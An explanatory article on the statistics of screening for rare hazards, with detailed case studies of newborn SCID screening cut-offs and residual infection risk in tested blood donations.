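# Sensitivity and coverage targets in screening for rare catastrophic hazards

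## What a screening result says about a rare hazard

Screening means examining many people, objects or events, most of them harmless, to find the few that are not. Hospital laboratories screen newborn babies for inherited diseases, blood services screen donations for viruses, and inspectors check nuclear plants for missing plutonium. In all three, the hazard is rare, missing it does great harm, and the screen does not catch everything. The people who run a screening programme have to decide how much to examine and how often the examination must catch a true case, while those who rely on it have to decide how far to trust a clean result.

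The cases that follow are newborn screening, blood testing, nuclear safeguards, asteroid surveys, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and tests of AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Diseases and asteroids do not react to the screen, but someone diverting plutonium or ordering a pathogen's DNA can look for gaps in it. A laboratory makes the same kind of decision millions of times and can count its errors, while a company decides only once whether to release a particular AI system.

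### Terms and a worked example

Sensitivity is the probability that a test flags a true case that it examines. Specificity is the probability that it passes something that is not a case. The base rate, or prevalence in medicine, is how common true cases are before any screening. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) used only these three quantities to work out what a positive result meant for one newborn baby. Assessing a whole programme also requires coverage, the share of the people, items, routes or dangers of concern that the screen examines. The paper's formula omits coverage because it starts from a baby who has already been tested.

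Suppose that 10 people in a population of one million have a dangerous condition, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A screening programme reaches 95% of the population, and its test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If the programme is equally likely to reach people with and without the condition, it examines 9.5 of the 10 cases on average. The test flags 90% of those, or 8.55, and misses the other 0.95. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the roughly 950,000 healthy people examined, or about 950.

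| | Flagged | Examined and passed | Never examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 8.55 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not cases | about 950 | about 949,040 | about 50,000 | 999,990 |

(The fractions are averages over many such populations.)

The overall detection probability, which is the chance that the programme catches a given case, is coverage times sensitivity, or 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The residual risk is the 1.45 cases out of 10 that remain after screening. It consists of 0.95 false negatives, which are true cases that were tested but missed, and 0.5 of a case that was never tested. Better chemistry can reduce only the false negatives. With coverage at 0.95, even a perfect test would find no more than 9.5 of the 10 cases.

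Multiplying coverage by sensitivity works only if cases are spread at random across the population. Suppose five of the ten cases are among the 5% of people the programme never reaches, perhaps because poverty both keeps them from clinics and causes the disease. The programme then finds 4.5 cases instead of 8.55, but its own figures for population coverage and sensitivity stay the same. The problem is much worse when adversaries deliberately exploit gaps in coverage, as a buyer of dangerous DNA might.

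An average can also mislead when a single miss is a catastrophe. If each of the ten cases has an independent 85.5% chance of detection, the chance of catching all ten is 0.855^10, or about 21%, so at least one case gets through roughly four times in five. The number of cases found is a fair measure of a programme's worth when the hazard is a treatable disease, but the chance of catching every case may matter more when it is a weapon or an epidemic.

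### What positive and negative results are worth

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives it as

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)].

The numerator is the chance of a true positive, and the denominator is the chance of any positive, true or false. In the example, the value is 0.000009 ÷ (0.000009 + 0.001), or about 0.9%. About one in every 112 people the test flags has the condition.

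Smith and his co-authors had a personal reason to do this calculation, because one of them was the father of Casey, a newborn who had tested positive for a disorder with an incidence of perhaps 1 in 250,000. The test was new, and the 13,000 babies screened before her had all tested negative. If the test's false-positive rate was exactly zero, Casey certainly had the disorder. If the rate was 1 in 13,000, her chance of having it was 4.9%, and at 3 in 13,000 it was 1.7%. Sensitivity had little effect, since lowering it from 100% to 90% reduced the 4.9% only to 4.5%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy.

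The same test can be useful in one population and nearly useless in another. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for developers of medical tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results and 89% of negative results are correct. If only 5% have it, those figures are 19% and 99%.

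That comparison treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* accepts this for practical purposes but adds that features of the population can make both shift along with the base rate. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment of the positive and negative predictive values*, they are strictly fixed only if disease status alone affects the test's outcome. Advanced disease is often easier to detect than early disease, so a sensitivity measured on very sick patients may not hold in a screening programme.

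The negative predictive value is the share of passed people who really are free of the condition:

negative predictive value = [(1 − base rate) × specificity] ÷ [(1 − base rate) × specificity + base rate × (1 − sensitivity)].

In the example, 99.9999% of negative results are correct. Of about 949,041 people who pass, 0.95 are expected to have the condition. Almost all of this accuracy comes from the rarity of the hazard, because each person already had a 99.999% chance of being healthy before the test. A negative result lowers a person's risk tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in a million. A far worse test, with a sensitivity of 50%, would still give negative results that were right 99.9995% of the time, so the share of negative results that are correct can't be used to tell a good test from a bad one.

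A procedure that never flags anyone has a higher percentage of correct results than the test in the example, even though it detects no cases. It is correct for 99.999% of the population, while the test, with its 950 false alarms, is correct for only 99.9% of the people it examines.

This happened in early tornado forecasting. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would occur in a given district over a period of hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the share of correct forecasts at 96.6%. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always predicted no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. The raw counts are more informative. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 recorded tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55%, and 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

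The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better score later that year: the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he wrongly predicted one. In modern terms, this is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Finley scores 0.523, a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero, and the test in the worked example scores 0.899. Peirce's score still gives the two error rates equal weight, which is hard to defend when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary phone call and a missed hazard leads to a death. He seems to have recognized this problem, since the same paper contains a formula for the average profit per prediction.

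### Performance targets and action thresholds

Costs help determine two quantities in a screening programme, the performance target and the action threshold. The performance target is the sensitivity, coverage or detection probability that the programme must reach. The action threshold is the level of hazard, or of belief in it, at which a decision-maker must act. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually expressed as percentages.

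The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* provides another tornado example. On 20 March 1948 a tornado destroyed 117 aircraft at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The commanding general told his weathermen that this must never happen again without a forecast. His order amounted to a sensitivity target of 100%, but it did not settle how likely a tornado had to be before they should announce one. Five days later two officers, Robert Miller and Ernest Fawbush, noticed a very similar weather pattern, and the general asked whether there was a good chance of a tornado that day. They weighed the pattern against the small odds of a second strike within a week and the public's likely reaction to a false alarm, and said yes. A tornado struck that evening, destroying 35 aircraft but killing no one.

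The weathermen could have met the general's target without any skill by forecasting a tornado every day. A sensitivity target therefore means little without a limit on false alarms. General William Hazen had gone to the opposite extreme in 1887, when he ended the army's tornado forecasts because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

The programme in the worked example finds 85.5% of cases, so it just meets a target of 85%. The target doesn't help a doctor decide what to do with a flagged patient whose chance of being ill is 1 in 112. That chance is good reason for a second blood test but a poor reason for dangerous surgery. Smith and his co-authors write that the thresholds for treatment depend on its potential benefits, harms and costs. A programme must also choose the cut-off, the reading above or below which a result counts as positive. Moving it to catch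 more cases also produces more false alarms, and newborn screening programmes set it by comparing the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

### When nothing has gone wrong so far

A rare hazard often produces no events to count. In the early 1990s, surgeons reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and some concluded that the technique was safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, answered with the rule of three, which J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand had set out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If none of n patients has the event, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n.

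The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of the event in one trial. The chance that one trial passes without it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, p is about 4.6/n. The approximation is good above about 30 trials and tolerable below that. At 20 trials it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

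Eypasch and his co-authors applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. A small series has a higher bound because it contains less evidence, even if the operation is no more dangerous. By the same rule, showing with 95% confidence that an event happens no more than once in 100,000 trials takes about 300,000 trials without one.

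The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent. If 300 trials are really ten different set-ups, each run thirty times with the same outcome every time, they provide only as much evidence as ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. The second is that the trials represent the conditions in which the event would matter. A clean record from expert surgeons operating on healthy patients puts no bound on the risk when beginners operate on frail ones, however many operations the record includes. No statistical correction can make up for this, because the data contain no information about those conditions.

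Using the upper bound as if it were the risk itself can also distort decisions. Suppose a new procedure has had no complications in 100 uses, so the upper bound on its complication rate is 3%, while an older procedure has a well-established rate of 1%. A hospital that compares 3% with 1% will reject the new procedure, although nothing has ever gone wrong with it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in this way when they are used in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds makes the problem worse, because the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5%.

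The alternative is to start from a prior, an explicit statement of what one believed before the trials, and update it. For Casey's test, Smith and his co-authors chose a prior equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding 13,000 tests without a false positive gave a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which put Casey's chance of having the disorder at 5.3%. This estimate depends on the prior, and other reasonable priors gave false-positive rates from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000. The choice would hardly have mattered with 100 false positives in 1.3 million tests, but such a record is seldom available for a rare hazard. An analyst choosing between options should therefore use a prior and state it openly, though the bound is better for showing how little a clean record proves.

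### Measuring sensitivity when true cases are few

The discussion so far has treated the 90% sensitivity as known. In practice it is the hardest of the quantities to measure, because it is the fraction of all true cases examined that the test detects, and the cases it missed have to be found another way, such as through a later illness or a more accurate test. Finley had the same problem because his reporting stations, though they numbered more than 800, were by his own admission too few to cover his districts. If nobody reported a tornado, a forecast that had missed it could be counted as correct.

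Even with perfect follow-up, the programme in the example examines only 9.5 true cases for every million people screened. If it examined ten and flagged them all, an exact calculation at 95% confidence shows that the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, and the sensitivity as low as 74%. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the programme needs 29 cases without a miss, which means screening about three million people. To show a sensitivity of at least 99%, it needs about 300 cases without a miss, which means screening more than 31 million people.

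A laboratory can get round the shortage of natural cases with positive controls, which are samples known to be positive that it puts through the test to measure how often the test catches them. Three hundred prepared samples are far easier to obtain than three hundred natural cases of a disease this rare. However, they measure sensitivity only to the kinds of sample that someone knew how to prepare, so the result still depends on the assumption that the trials are realistic. Smith and his co-authors add that with very accurate tests, human error may matter more than the test itself. Controls have to be handled by the same people and labelled in the same way as ordinary samples, or the measured sensitivity will leave out those errors.

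## Cut-offs for rare, severe diseases in newborn screening

Severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) is a group of inherited disorders in which a baby makes few or no working T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. It affects one or two babies in every 100,000, making it about as rare as the condition in the worked example. Most affected babies look healthy at birth, but without treatment they usually die of infections within a year. A transplant of blood-forming stem cells can give them a working immune system, and it is more likely to succeed if done before the first serious infection. A missed case can therefore be fatal, while a false alarm means another blood test and an anxious wait for the family.

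### From heel prick to diagnosis

In England, health staff prick the baby's heel on the fifth day after birth and soak drops of blood into circles on a card. The *Newborn blood spot screening standards* set a target for the English programme of at least 95% of cards reaching the laboratory within three working days. The laboratory asks for a new sample if the card holds too little blood, if staff took the sample before day five, or if the card spent more than 14 days in transit.

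To screen for SCID, the laboratory punches a small disc out of the dried blood and counts T-cell receptor excision circles (TRECs), loops of DNA that form as T cells develop. Babies with SCID have almost no TRECs, whereas healthy newborns have many. Because a low count suggests SCID, raising the cut-off makes the test more sensitive and less specific. When a count falls below the cut-off, the laboratory usually repeats the test on more blood from the same card before alerting anyone.

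*Assessing the cost-effectiveness of screening for Severe Combined Immunodeficiency (SCID)* (Chilcott, Bessey and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. A clinical team telephones the parents, sees the baby and takes fresh blood for flow cytometry, which counts the T cells directly. The baby may have SCID, another T-cell shortage or a normal count. Genetic tests can then look for the faulty gene.

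### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

A programme has to justify looking for a disease before it chooses a cut-off. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), written for the World Health Organization, set out ten criteria that the public health site HealthKnowledge still lists. The disease should be an important health problem with an early stage that doctors can recognise, and they should understand how it develops. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The test should be suitable, and acceptable to the population. The cost of finding cases should be in balance with medical spending as a whole, and the search should be ongoing, not a single round.

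None of the ten criteria specifies a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, uses a longer list derived from the same ideas. That list calls for a "suitable cut-off level defined and agreed" but doesn't specify how to find one.

### Where costs put the cut-off

Each cut-off gives a test one sensitivity and one false-positive rate (one minus the specificity). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is so strict that the test flags nobody, to the top right, where the test flags everyone. For a good test, the curve rises almost vertically at first and then flattens, because a strict cut-off picks out the obvious cases and each further loosening flags more healthy babies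 for each additional case it detects.

Let π be the base rate, S the sensitivity, F the false-positive rate and R the loss ratio, the cost of missing a true case divided by the cost of a false alarm. If one false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss per baby examined is

π × R × (1 − S) + (1 − π) × F.

The first term is the loss from missed cases and the second is the loss from false alarms. Loosening the cut-off slightly raises S by a small amount dS and F by a small amount dF. The loss from missed cases falls by π × R × dS, while the loss from false alarms rises by (1 − π) × dF. Loosening pays as long as the fall is larger than the rise, so the expected loss is lowest where the two are equal:

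dS ÷ dF = [(1 − π) ÷ π] ÷ R.

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. For a disease that affects 1 baby in 58,000, the odds against a baby having it are 57,999 to 1. With a loss ratio of 10,000, the best cut-off is where the slope is 57,999 ÷ 10,000, or about 5.8. Loosening the cut-off further is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by at least 5.8 percentage points for every percentage point added to the false-positive rate. This is equivalent to accepting up to 10,000 extra false alarms for each extra case caught.

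A steeper target slope means a stricter cut-off. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the target slope would be 57,999 and the laboratory should flag hardly anyone. Peirce's score, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is highest where the slope is 1, so using it here would mean treating a miss as about 58,000 times worse than a false alarm. Because healthy babies far outnumber affected ones, even a hospital that considers a miss 10,000 times worse should choose a somewhat stricter cut-off than the one that maximizes Peirce's score.

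*Newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID)* (Westwood, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2014 British laboratory study in which Adams and colleagues tested five cut-offs on more than 5,000 ordinary blood spots and on spots from 18 babies known to have SCID. A cut-off of 20 TREC copies per microlitre flagged 0.04% of the ordinary samples, and a cut-off of 40 flagged 1%. At a slope of 5.8, the higher cut-off must raise sensitivity by about 5.6 percentage points, or one more case in every 18, to justify the extra 0.96 points of false positives. If the cut-off of 20 already detected all 18 babies, the experiment would give no reason to prefer 40.

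The same losses also determine when to refer a baby. Let p be the chance that the baby has the disease, given the reading. Ignoring the result has an expected loss of p × R, and referring the baby has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral is better when p is above 1 ÷ (1 + R), which is 1 in 10,001 when R is 10,000. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this kind of rule for treatment in 1975. Their threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one.

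This threshold and the ROC slope express the same rule. The slope at a cut-off is how many times more likely an affected baby is than a healthy one to have a reading exactly at that cut-off. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 57,999 by a slope of 5.8 gives odds of 1 to 10,000, which is the referral threshold. The calculation assumes that the curve bends smoothly and that every false alarm causes about the same loss. It also assumes a loss ratio of 10,000, which is illustrative rather than measured.

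### SCID screening in 11 US programmes

Wisconsin began testing newborns for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) in 2008. Kwan, Abraham and colleagues (2014), in *Newborn Screening for Severe Combined Immunodeficiency in 11 Screening Programs*, asked every US programme active by July 2013 for its results and received them from ten states and the Navajo Nation. These programmes had tested 3,030,083 infants and referred 1,265 for flow cytometry. They found 52 with SCID, or 1 in 58,000 of those tested. Doctors had previously estimated the rate at about 1 in 100,000.

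About 1 referral in 24 led to a diagnosis of SCID. The other 1,213 babies were false positives, a rate of 0.04%, although around 400 of them had some other shortage of T cells. A 4% chance of SCID is some 400 times the 1-in-10,001 threshold for referral, but it would not justify a transplant. Of the 49 infants treated, 45 survived. Four died after a transplant, two of them from the toxic effects of a chemotherapy drug. If a transplant were ten times as likely to save a baby with SCID as to kill a healthy one, the treatment threshold would be a 1-in-11 chance of SCID, or about 9%. Flow cytometry is needed to raise the probability of SCID from 4% to near certainty.

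The programmes used different cut-offs, which makes the study a rough natural experiment. California referred 15 babies per 100,000 and found 1.7 cases per 100,000. New York referred 98 and found 2.0, and Texas referred 136 and found 1.1. The differences in SCID incidence between the states were not statistically significant, so the programmes that referred fewer babies did not obviously miss more cases. However, the 95% confidence interval for New York ran from 0.8 to 3.3 cases per 100,000. With a loss ratio of 10,000, New York's 83 extra referrals per 100,000 would be justified if they caught one extra case in 12 million births. The whole study covered only about a quarter that many babies, so comparing the states could not have detected such a small gain.

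None of the 11 programmes knew of a baby with SCID whom the test had missed. As with the rule of three, the highest miss rate m consistent with this record at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − m)⁵² = 0.05, which gives m = 5.6%, so the sensitivity could be as low as 94.4%. To justify moving from 20 copies to 40 in the British experiment, sensitivity would have to rise by almost exactly 5.6 percentage points. The 40-copy cut-off would therefore break even only if the miss rate were at the upper limit consistent with the three million tests.

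The bound also holds only if the programmes learned of every missed case. Specialists in each state met public health staff regularly to look for missed cases, which is a reasonable safeguard for a disease that only a few centres treat. But Kwan and colleagues conclude from the higher incidence that some babies with SCID had previously died of infections undiagnosed. A baby who died after a false negative result could go uncounted in the same way.

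All 53 newborn screening programmes in the United States and its territories offered screening for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) by December 2018 (Sheller, Ojodu and colleagues, 2020, *The Landscape of Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Newborn Screening in the United States*). California later reported two children with late-onset SCID whom the test had missed, which put its sensitivity at 96%. Westwood and colleagues reviewed nine reports from established programmes around the world, including California's. Three of the others reported no missed cases, five did not say whether any had been missed, and none of the nine explained how the programme had searched for them. The reviewers conclude that it is unclear whether the test's apparently high sensitivity is real.

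England tried the test in part of its health service from September 2021 to March 2024. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary newborn screening for severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID)* (2026) reports that 955,507 babies were screened, with 568 suspected cases and 12 confirmed. Without screening, only two of the 12 would have been found before they fell ill. About 1 suspected case in 47 was real, half the American rate. The evaluation found no evidence of missed cases, but with 12 cases the upper bound on the miss rate is 22%.

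### Babies without a result

A sensitive test helps only the babies whose blood spot cards reach the laboratory. The English standards therefore also measure coverage, the percentage of eligible babies who have a conclusive result by 17 days of age. The acceptable level is at least 95% and the achievable level is 99%. The same levels apply to babies under one who move into an area, but their results are due within 21 days of the local child health department learning of them. Babies whose parents refuse the test count as not covered.

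The coverage measure uses the result for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, so a baby can count as covered while another test on the same card still has no valid result. To find such gaps, child health offices must check their records at least once a week for babies between 17 days and one year old with a missing or incomplete result for any of the conditions. Local staff then follow up with each family. According to Public Health England (2020), every service that reported data met this standard the year before, and nearly 90% met the stricter version that starts at 14 days. A national IT system, described in the user guide *Newborn blood spot screening* (2025), also reduces the risk that a baby misses the test or has it late.

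For SCID, raising coverage from the acceptable level of 95% to the achievable level of 99% would help more than making the test perfect. About 600,000 babies are born in the UK each year, and Chilcott and colleagues estimate that 1.89 per 100,000 have SCID. At 95% coverage, 30,000 babies would lack a timely result, and on average 0.57 of them would have SCID. At 99% coverage, that average would fall to 0.11. Chilcott and colleagues expect the test itself to miss about 0.3 cases a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of raising coverage, since many of the 30,000 would get a late result instead of none. It also assumes that babies without a result are no more likely than others to have the disease.

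### What happens when a programme moves its cut-off

A pilot programme in western Ukraine treated anything below 5,000 TREC copies per million cells as abnormal for its first 4,833 babies, then lowered the cut-off to 2,000 for the next 5,517. Westwood and colleagues report that the share of samples needing a retest fell from 7.6% to 4.1%, and the share of babies who had to give a new sample fell from 0.9% to 0.5%. The effect on missed cases is unknown, because the pilot found only one case of SCID, in a baby with no TRECs, and either cut-off would have caught it.

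England has better evidence, although it comes from reanalysing old results rather than changing a running programme. Chilcott and colleagues compared three sets of cut-offs on the same 459,367 tests. Each set has a cut-off below which the laboratory retests, a cut-off below which it refers the baby, and a separate cut-off for immediately referring premature babies in intensive care.

| | Loosest set | Middle set | Strictest set |
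|---|---|---|---|
| Retest below | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Refer below | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Refer premature babies in intensive care immediately below | 4 | 4 | 1.08 |
| Babies referred | 112 | 95 | 85 |
| Expected share of referrals with SCID | 8.2% | 9.6% | 10.8% |

Chilcott and colleagues used the strictest set of cut-offs in their main analysis because it reduced referrals among very premature babies without missing any known case of SCID. It avoids 27 referrals compared with the loosest set. At a loss ratio of 10,000, avoiding them is worthwhile only if the strictest set misses no more than one extra case in 170 million births, or nearly three centuries of births in Britain.

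The loss ratio may well be lower than 10,000. Chilcott and colleagues expect screening to gain about 55 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year in full health) a year from roughly ten additional early diagnoses, or 5.5 for each diagnosis. If a false alarm took 0.01 QALYs from a family, the loss ratio would be 550 and the target slope about 105. The stricter cut-offs would then be worthwhile even if they missed one extra case in about nine million births. The sample contained perhaps nine cases, which is far too few to show that the cut-offs are worthwhile at either loss ratio, and the team chose the cut-offs to fit those same cases.

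The case for the stricter set therefore has to rest on biology. Premature babies often have few TRECs simply because their immune systems are immature, and Gaviglio, Lasarev and colleagues (2023), in *Newborn Screening for Severe Combined Immunodeficiency*, report that these babies account for a disproportionate share of false positives. A programme can retest them later, which is safer than clearing them with no further test. The English figures fit this explanation, since repeat tests at term rose from 12 to 37 from the middle set to the strictest, while referrals fell by ten.

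### False alarms, overdiagnosis and second-tier tests

Critics of screening object that false alarms do more harm, and more kinds of harm, than the small fixed loss assumed in the formula. The UK National Screening Committee lists overdiagnosis, overtreatment, false reassurance and uncertain findings among the possible harms. For SCID, Chilcott and colleagues expect 35 to 68 British babies a year to receive a false positive result, even with the strictest cut-offs. About 65 more would have a T-cell shortage other than SCID. Of these, about four would have a lasting shortage with no known cause, and four more would recover without treatment. Doctors often have little to offer such families beyond monitoring, and the children's long-term prospects are uncertain.

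Chilcott and colleagues tried to weigh these harms. They estimated the net effect on parents as a loss of one quality-adjusted life year annually, with a range from a loss of nine to a gain of four, after counting the bereavements that screening prevents. Even a loss of nine is small compared with the central estimate of 55 years gained by the babies, though that estimate is also uncertain, with a range from 5 to 97. The model leaves out the long-term costs and health effects of T-cell shortages other than SCID, so it cannot show whether finding them does more good than harm.

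Some of these findings save lives. Among the 411 American infants with other T-cell shortages, four had defects serious enough to need a stem cell or thymus tissue transplant. But 29 had low counts only because they were born early, and their counts would return to normal with time.

Defenders of lenient cut-offs reply that a second-tier test can restore specificity. In a two-tier programme, the first test deliberately flags too many babies, and a different or later test clears most of them. If a baby has to be positive on both tests and the tests' errors are independent, the sensitivities multiply, as do the false-positive rates. If each test has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, requiring a positive result on both lowers sensitivity to 98% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%.

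When a premature baby has a low count, Arizona takes a new sample once the baby reaches what would have been term. In the report that Westwood and colleagues reviewed, all 75 such babies had normal results on the new sample. A similar policy cleared 34 of 48 very small babies in New Zealand and seven of nine in Singapore.

A Russian pilot used several tiers of testing to screen 202,908 infants in 2022 and 2023. Laboratories retested about 5% of the samples, or more than 10,000, and 93 babies remained positive after all the repeat tests. Flow cytometry found abnormal results in 18 of them, and genetic sequencing then identified 14 with inherited immune disorders, including seven with SCID. Each extra tier creates another chance to miss a case. Parents of eight of the 93 refused flow cytometry and one baby died before having it, so almost a tenth of the positives never reached the second tier.

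The arithmetic is also too favourable when two tests share a weakness, because both miss the same babies. Repeating a TREC count on the same card corrects a laboratory error, but it cannot detect a disorder that leaves TRECs normal. Kwan and colleagues describe such disorders, in which the T cells form but do not work properly, and suggest that finding them may require sequencing the baby's genes.

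Sequencing also misses cases. Of the 48 American infants with SCID who had genetic testing, eight had no mutation in any gene then known to cause the disease. A programme that used a negative genetic result to dismiss a low T-cell count would have missed all eight. Researchers have linked more genes to SCID since then, so the proportion is probably lower now. Still, it is safer to use sequencing to explain a low count after flow cytometry has confirmed it. Sequencing may also help with overdiagnosis, because flow cytometry can confirm that a baby's count is low, but doctors need to know the cause to tell whether the child needs treatment.

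### Deciding whether to add SCID

A screening programme could have the right cut-off and still not be worth running, because most of its costs are the same at every cut-off. Chilcott and colleagues estimate that SCID screening would add £5.3 million a year to British testing and diagnosis costs, with savings on care offsetting about £460,000 of that. The net cost is £87,813 per quality-adjusted life year gained, nearly three times the £30,000 limit they apply. Earlier studies estimated about $34,000 in Australia and €42,000 in the Netherlands.

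In its 2026 evidence summary, the UK National Screening Committee recommended continuing the English evaluation without extending it to the rest of the country. The committee's page, *SCID*, still advises against a national programme and puts the next review in 2029 or 2030. The committee wants to know, among other things, whether follow-on tests, including genetic ones, could make the screening more accurate.

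Immunologists objected to judging the test on cost alone. The British Society for Immunology's *UK National Screening Committee consultation on newborn screening for Severe Combined Immunodeficiency* (2025) accepts that screening is not cost-effective by the committee's measure, but calls it "extremely clinically effective" and argues that the model probably underestimates its value. Other respondents pointed out that continuing the evaluation leaves babies born outside the evaluation area unprotected. The committee replied that it has to weigh benefits and harms across all 600,000 babies born each year.

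The decision may eventually depend on whether the health service also screens for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that newer laboratory kits can test for in the same run as SCID. If the health service were already paying to screen for that disease, adding SCID would cost £4,409 per quality-adjusted year. Dividing the laboratory costs according to how common the two diseases are gives £8,062. Both figures are far below the limit, without any change to the SCID test's sensitivity or cut-offs.

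## The risk that remains after blood donations are tested

Blood services in Britain and the United States test every donation for HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C, so coverage for these viruses is complete. The tests still miss some infectious donations, because a newly infected donor can carry enough virus to infect a patient but too little to detect. The sensitivity of a blood test changes from day to day as the virus multiplies in the donor, whereas a baby with SCID has a low TREC count from birth.

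### The window period

The window period is the time when a donor is infectious but the test cannot yet detect the infection. Its length depends on what the test measures. Antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes against a virus, can take weeks to appear. Nucleic acid testing (NAT) finds infections sooner because it copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect.

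No test can eliminate the window completely, because a patient receives far more blood than the laboratory examines. A Mexican hospital study, *Donated Blood Screening for HIV, HCV and HBV by ID-NAT*, counts the window from when 20 ml of a donor's plasma contains at least one virus particle. In *Preliminary survey of dengue, Zika and chikungunya viruses by nucleic acid test*, a laboratory in Shenzhen took 0.05 ml from each donation. If there is only one particle in 20 ml, the chance that a 0.05 ml sample contains it is 1 in 400, regardless of the test's chemistry.

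Suppose that donors catch a virus at a rate of 2 per 100,000 person-years, or two new infections a year among 100,000 donors, and that the window lasts nine days. A donation falls in the window if the donor became infectious during the previous nine days, so

residual risk per donation = incidence × (window in days ÷ 365) = 0.00002 × 9 ÷ 365 = 0.00000049,

or about 1 in 2 million. Halving either the incidence or the window halves the risk.

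The formula assumes that the timing of a donation is independent of the timing of infection. More donations will fall in the window than the formula predicts if people give blood to get a free HIV test after a risky encounter, and fewer will if early symptoms keep infected people from donating.

### Current estimates for Britain and the United States

The latest British figures come from *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025) by JPAC, the committee that advises the UK blood services. JPAC estimates that from 2022 to 2024, 1.09 donations per million were potentially infectious with hepatitis B but passed the tests (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 3.35). The estimate is 0.10 per million for HIV and less than 0.01 for hepatitis C. At 1.7 million donations a year, Britain would miss about two hepatitis B donations a year, one HIV donation every six years, and at most one hepatitis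 C donation every 59 years.

The HIV figure comes directly from the formula. Nine repeat donors turned positive during 2.3 million person-years, an incidence of 0.39 per 100,000, and the window is nine days. With so few cases, a few more can change the estimate a lot. It is double the estimate for 2021 to 2023 because six repeat donors turned positive in 2024 instead of the usual two or three.

For hepatitis C, no repeat donor turned positive, so JPAC based its figure on the estimate that one case would have given. The rule of three gives a slightly less reassuring figure. Zero infections in 2.3 million person-years is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3 per million person-years. With a four-day window, that upper limit corresponds to a risk of 0.014 per million donations, or 1 in 70 million.

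These figures are for potentially infectious donations, not all of which would infect a patient, and they leave out some infections. The hepatitis B estimate excludes occult infections, in which the virus persists at very low levels, though British services have used an additional antibody test to find them since 2022. JPAC doesn't routinely estimate the risk from hepatitis E, which people usually catch from food. In England, the estimated risk for 2016 to 2020 was between 23 and 46 per million whole blood donations with a seven-day window, and twice that with a 14-day window. Even 23 per million is about 20 times the hepatitis B risk.

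JPAC compares its estimates with one in a million but sets no maximum. If one in a million were the target, the incidence of a virus with a 30-day window would have to be below 1.2 per 100,000 person-years. The incidence of hepatitis B is just under that limit among repeat donors, at 1.10, but it is 3.70 among first-time donors, which gives a residual risk of about 3 per million. A service could meet the target by turning away all new donors, but it would eventually run out of blood.

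A more practical way to lower incidence is to defer people who have recently been at risk. In 2020 the United States shortened this deferral from 12 months to three. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that the residual risk of HIV nonetheless fell from 0.45 to 0.23 per million donations, as did the risks for hepatitis B and C. Three months is three times JPAC's longest window, so most people infected before the deferral began should test positive by the time they return. AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025) reports that the researchers could not adjust for outside factors, so the data do not show that the shorter deferral made blood safer.

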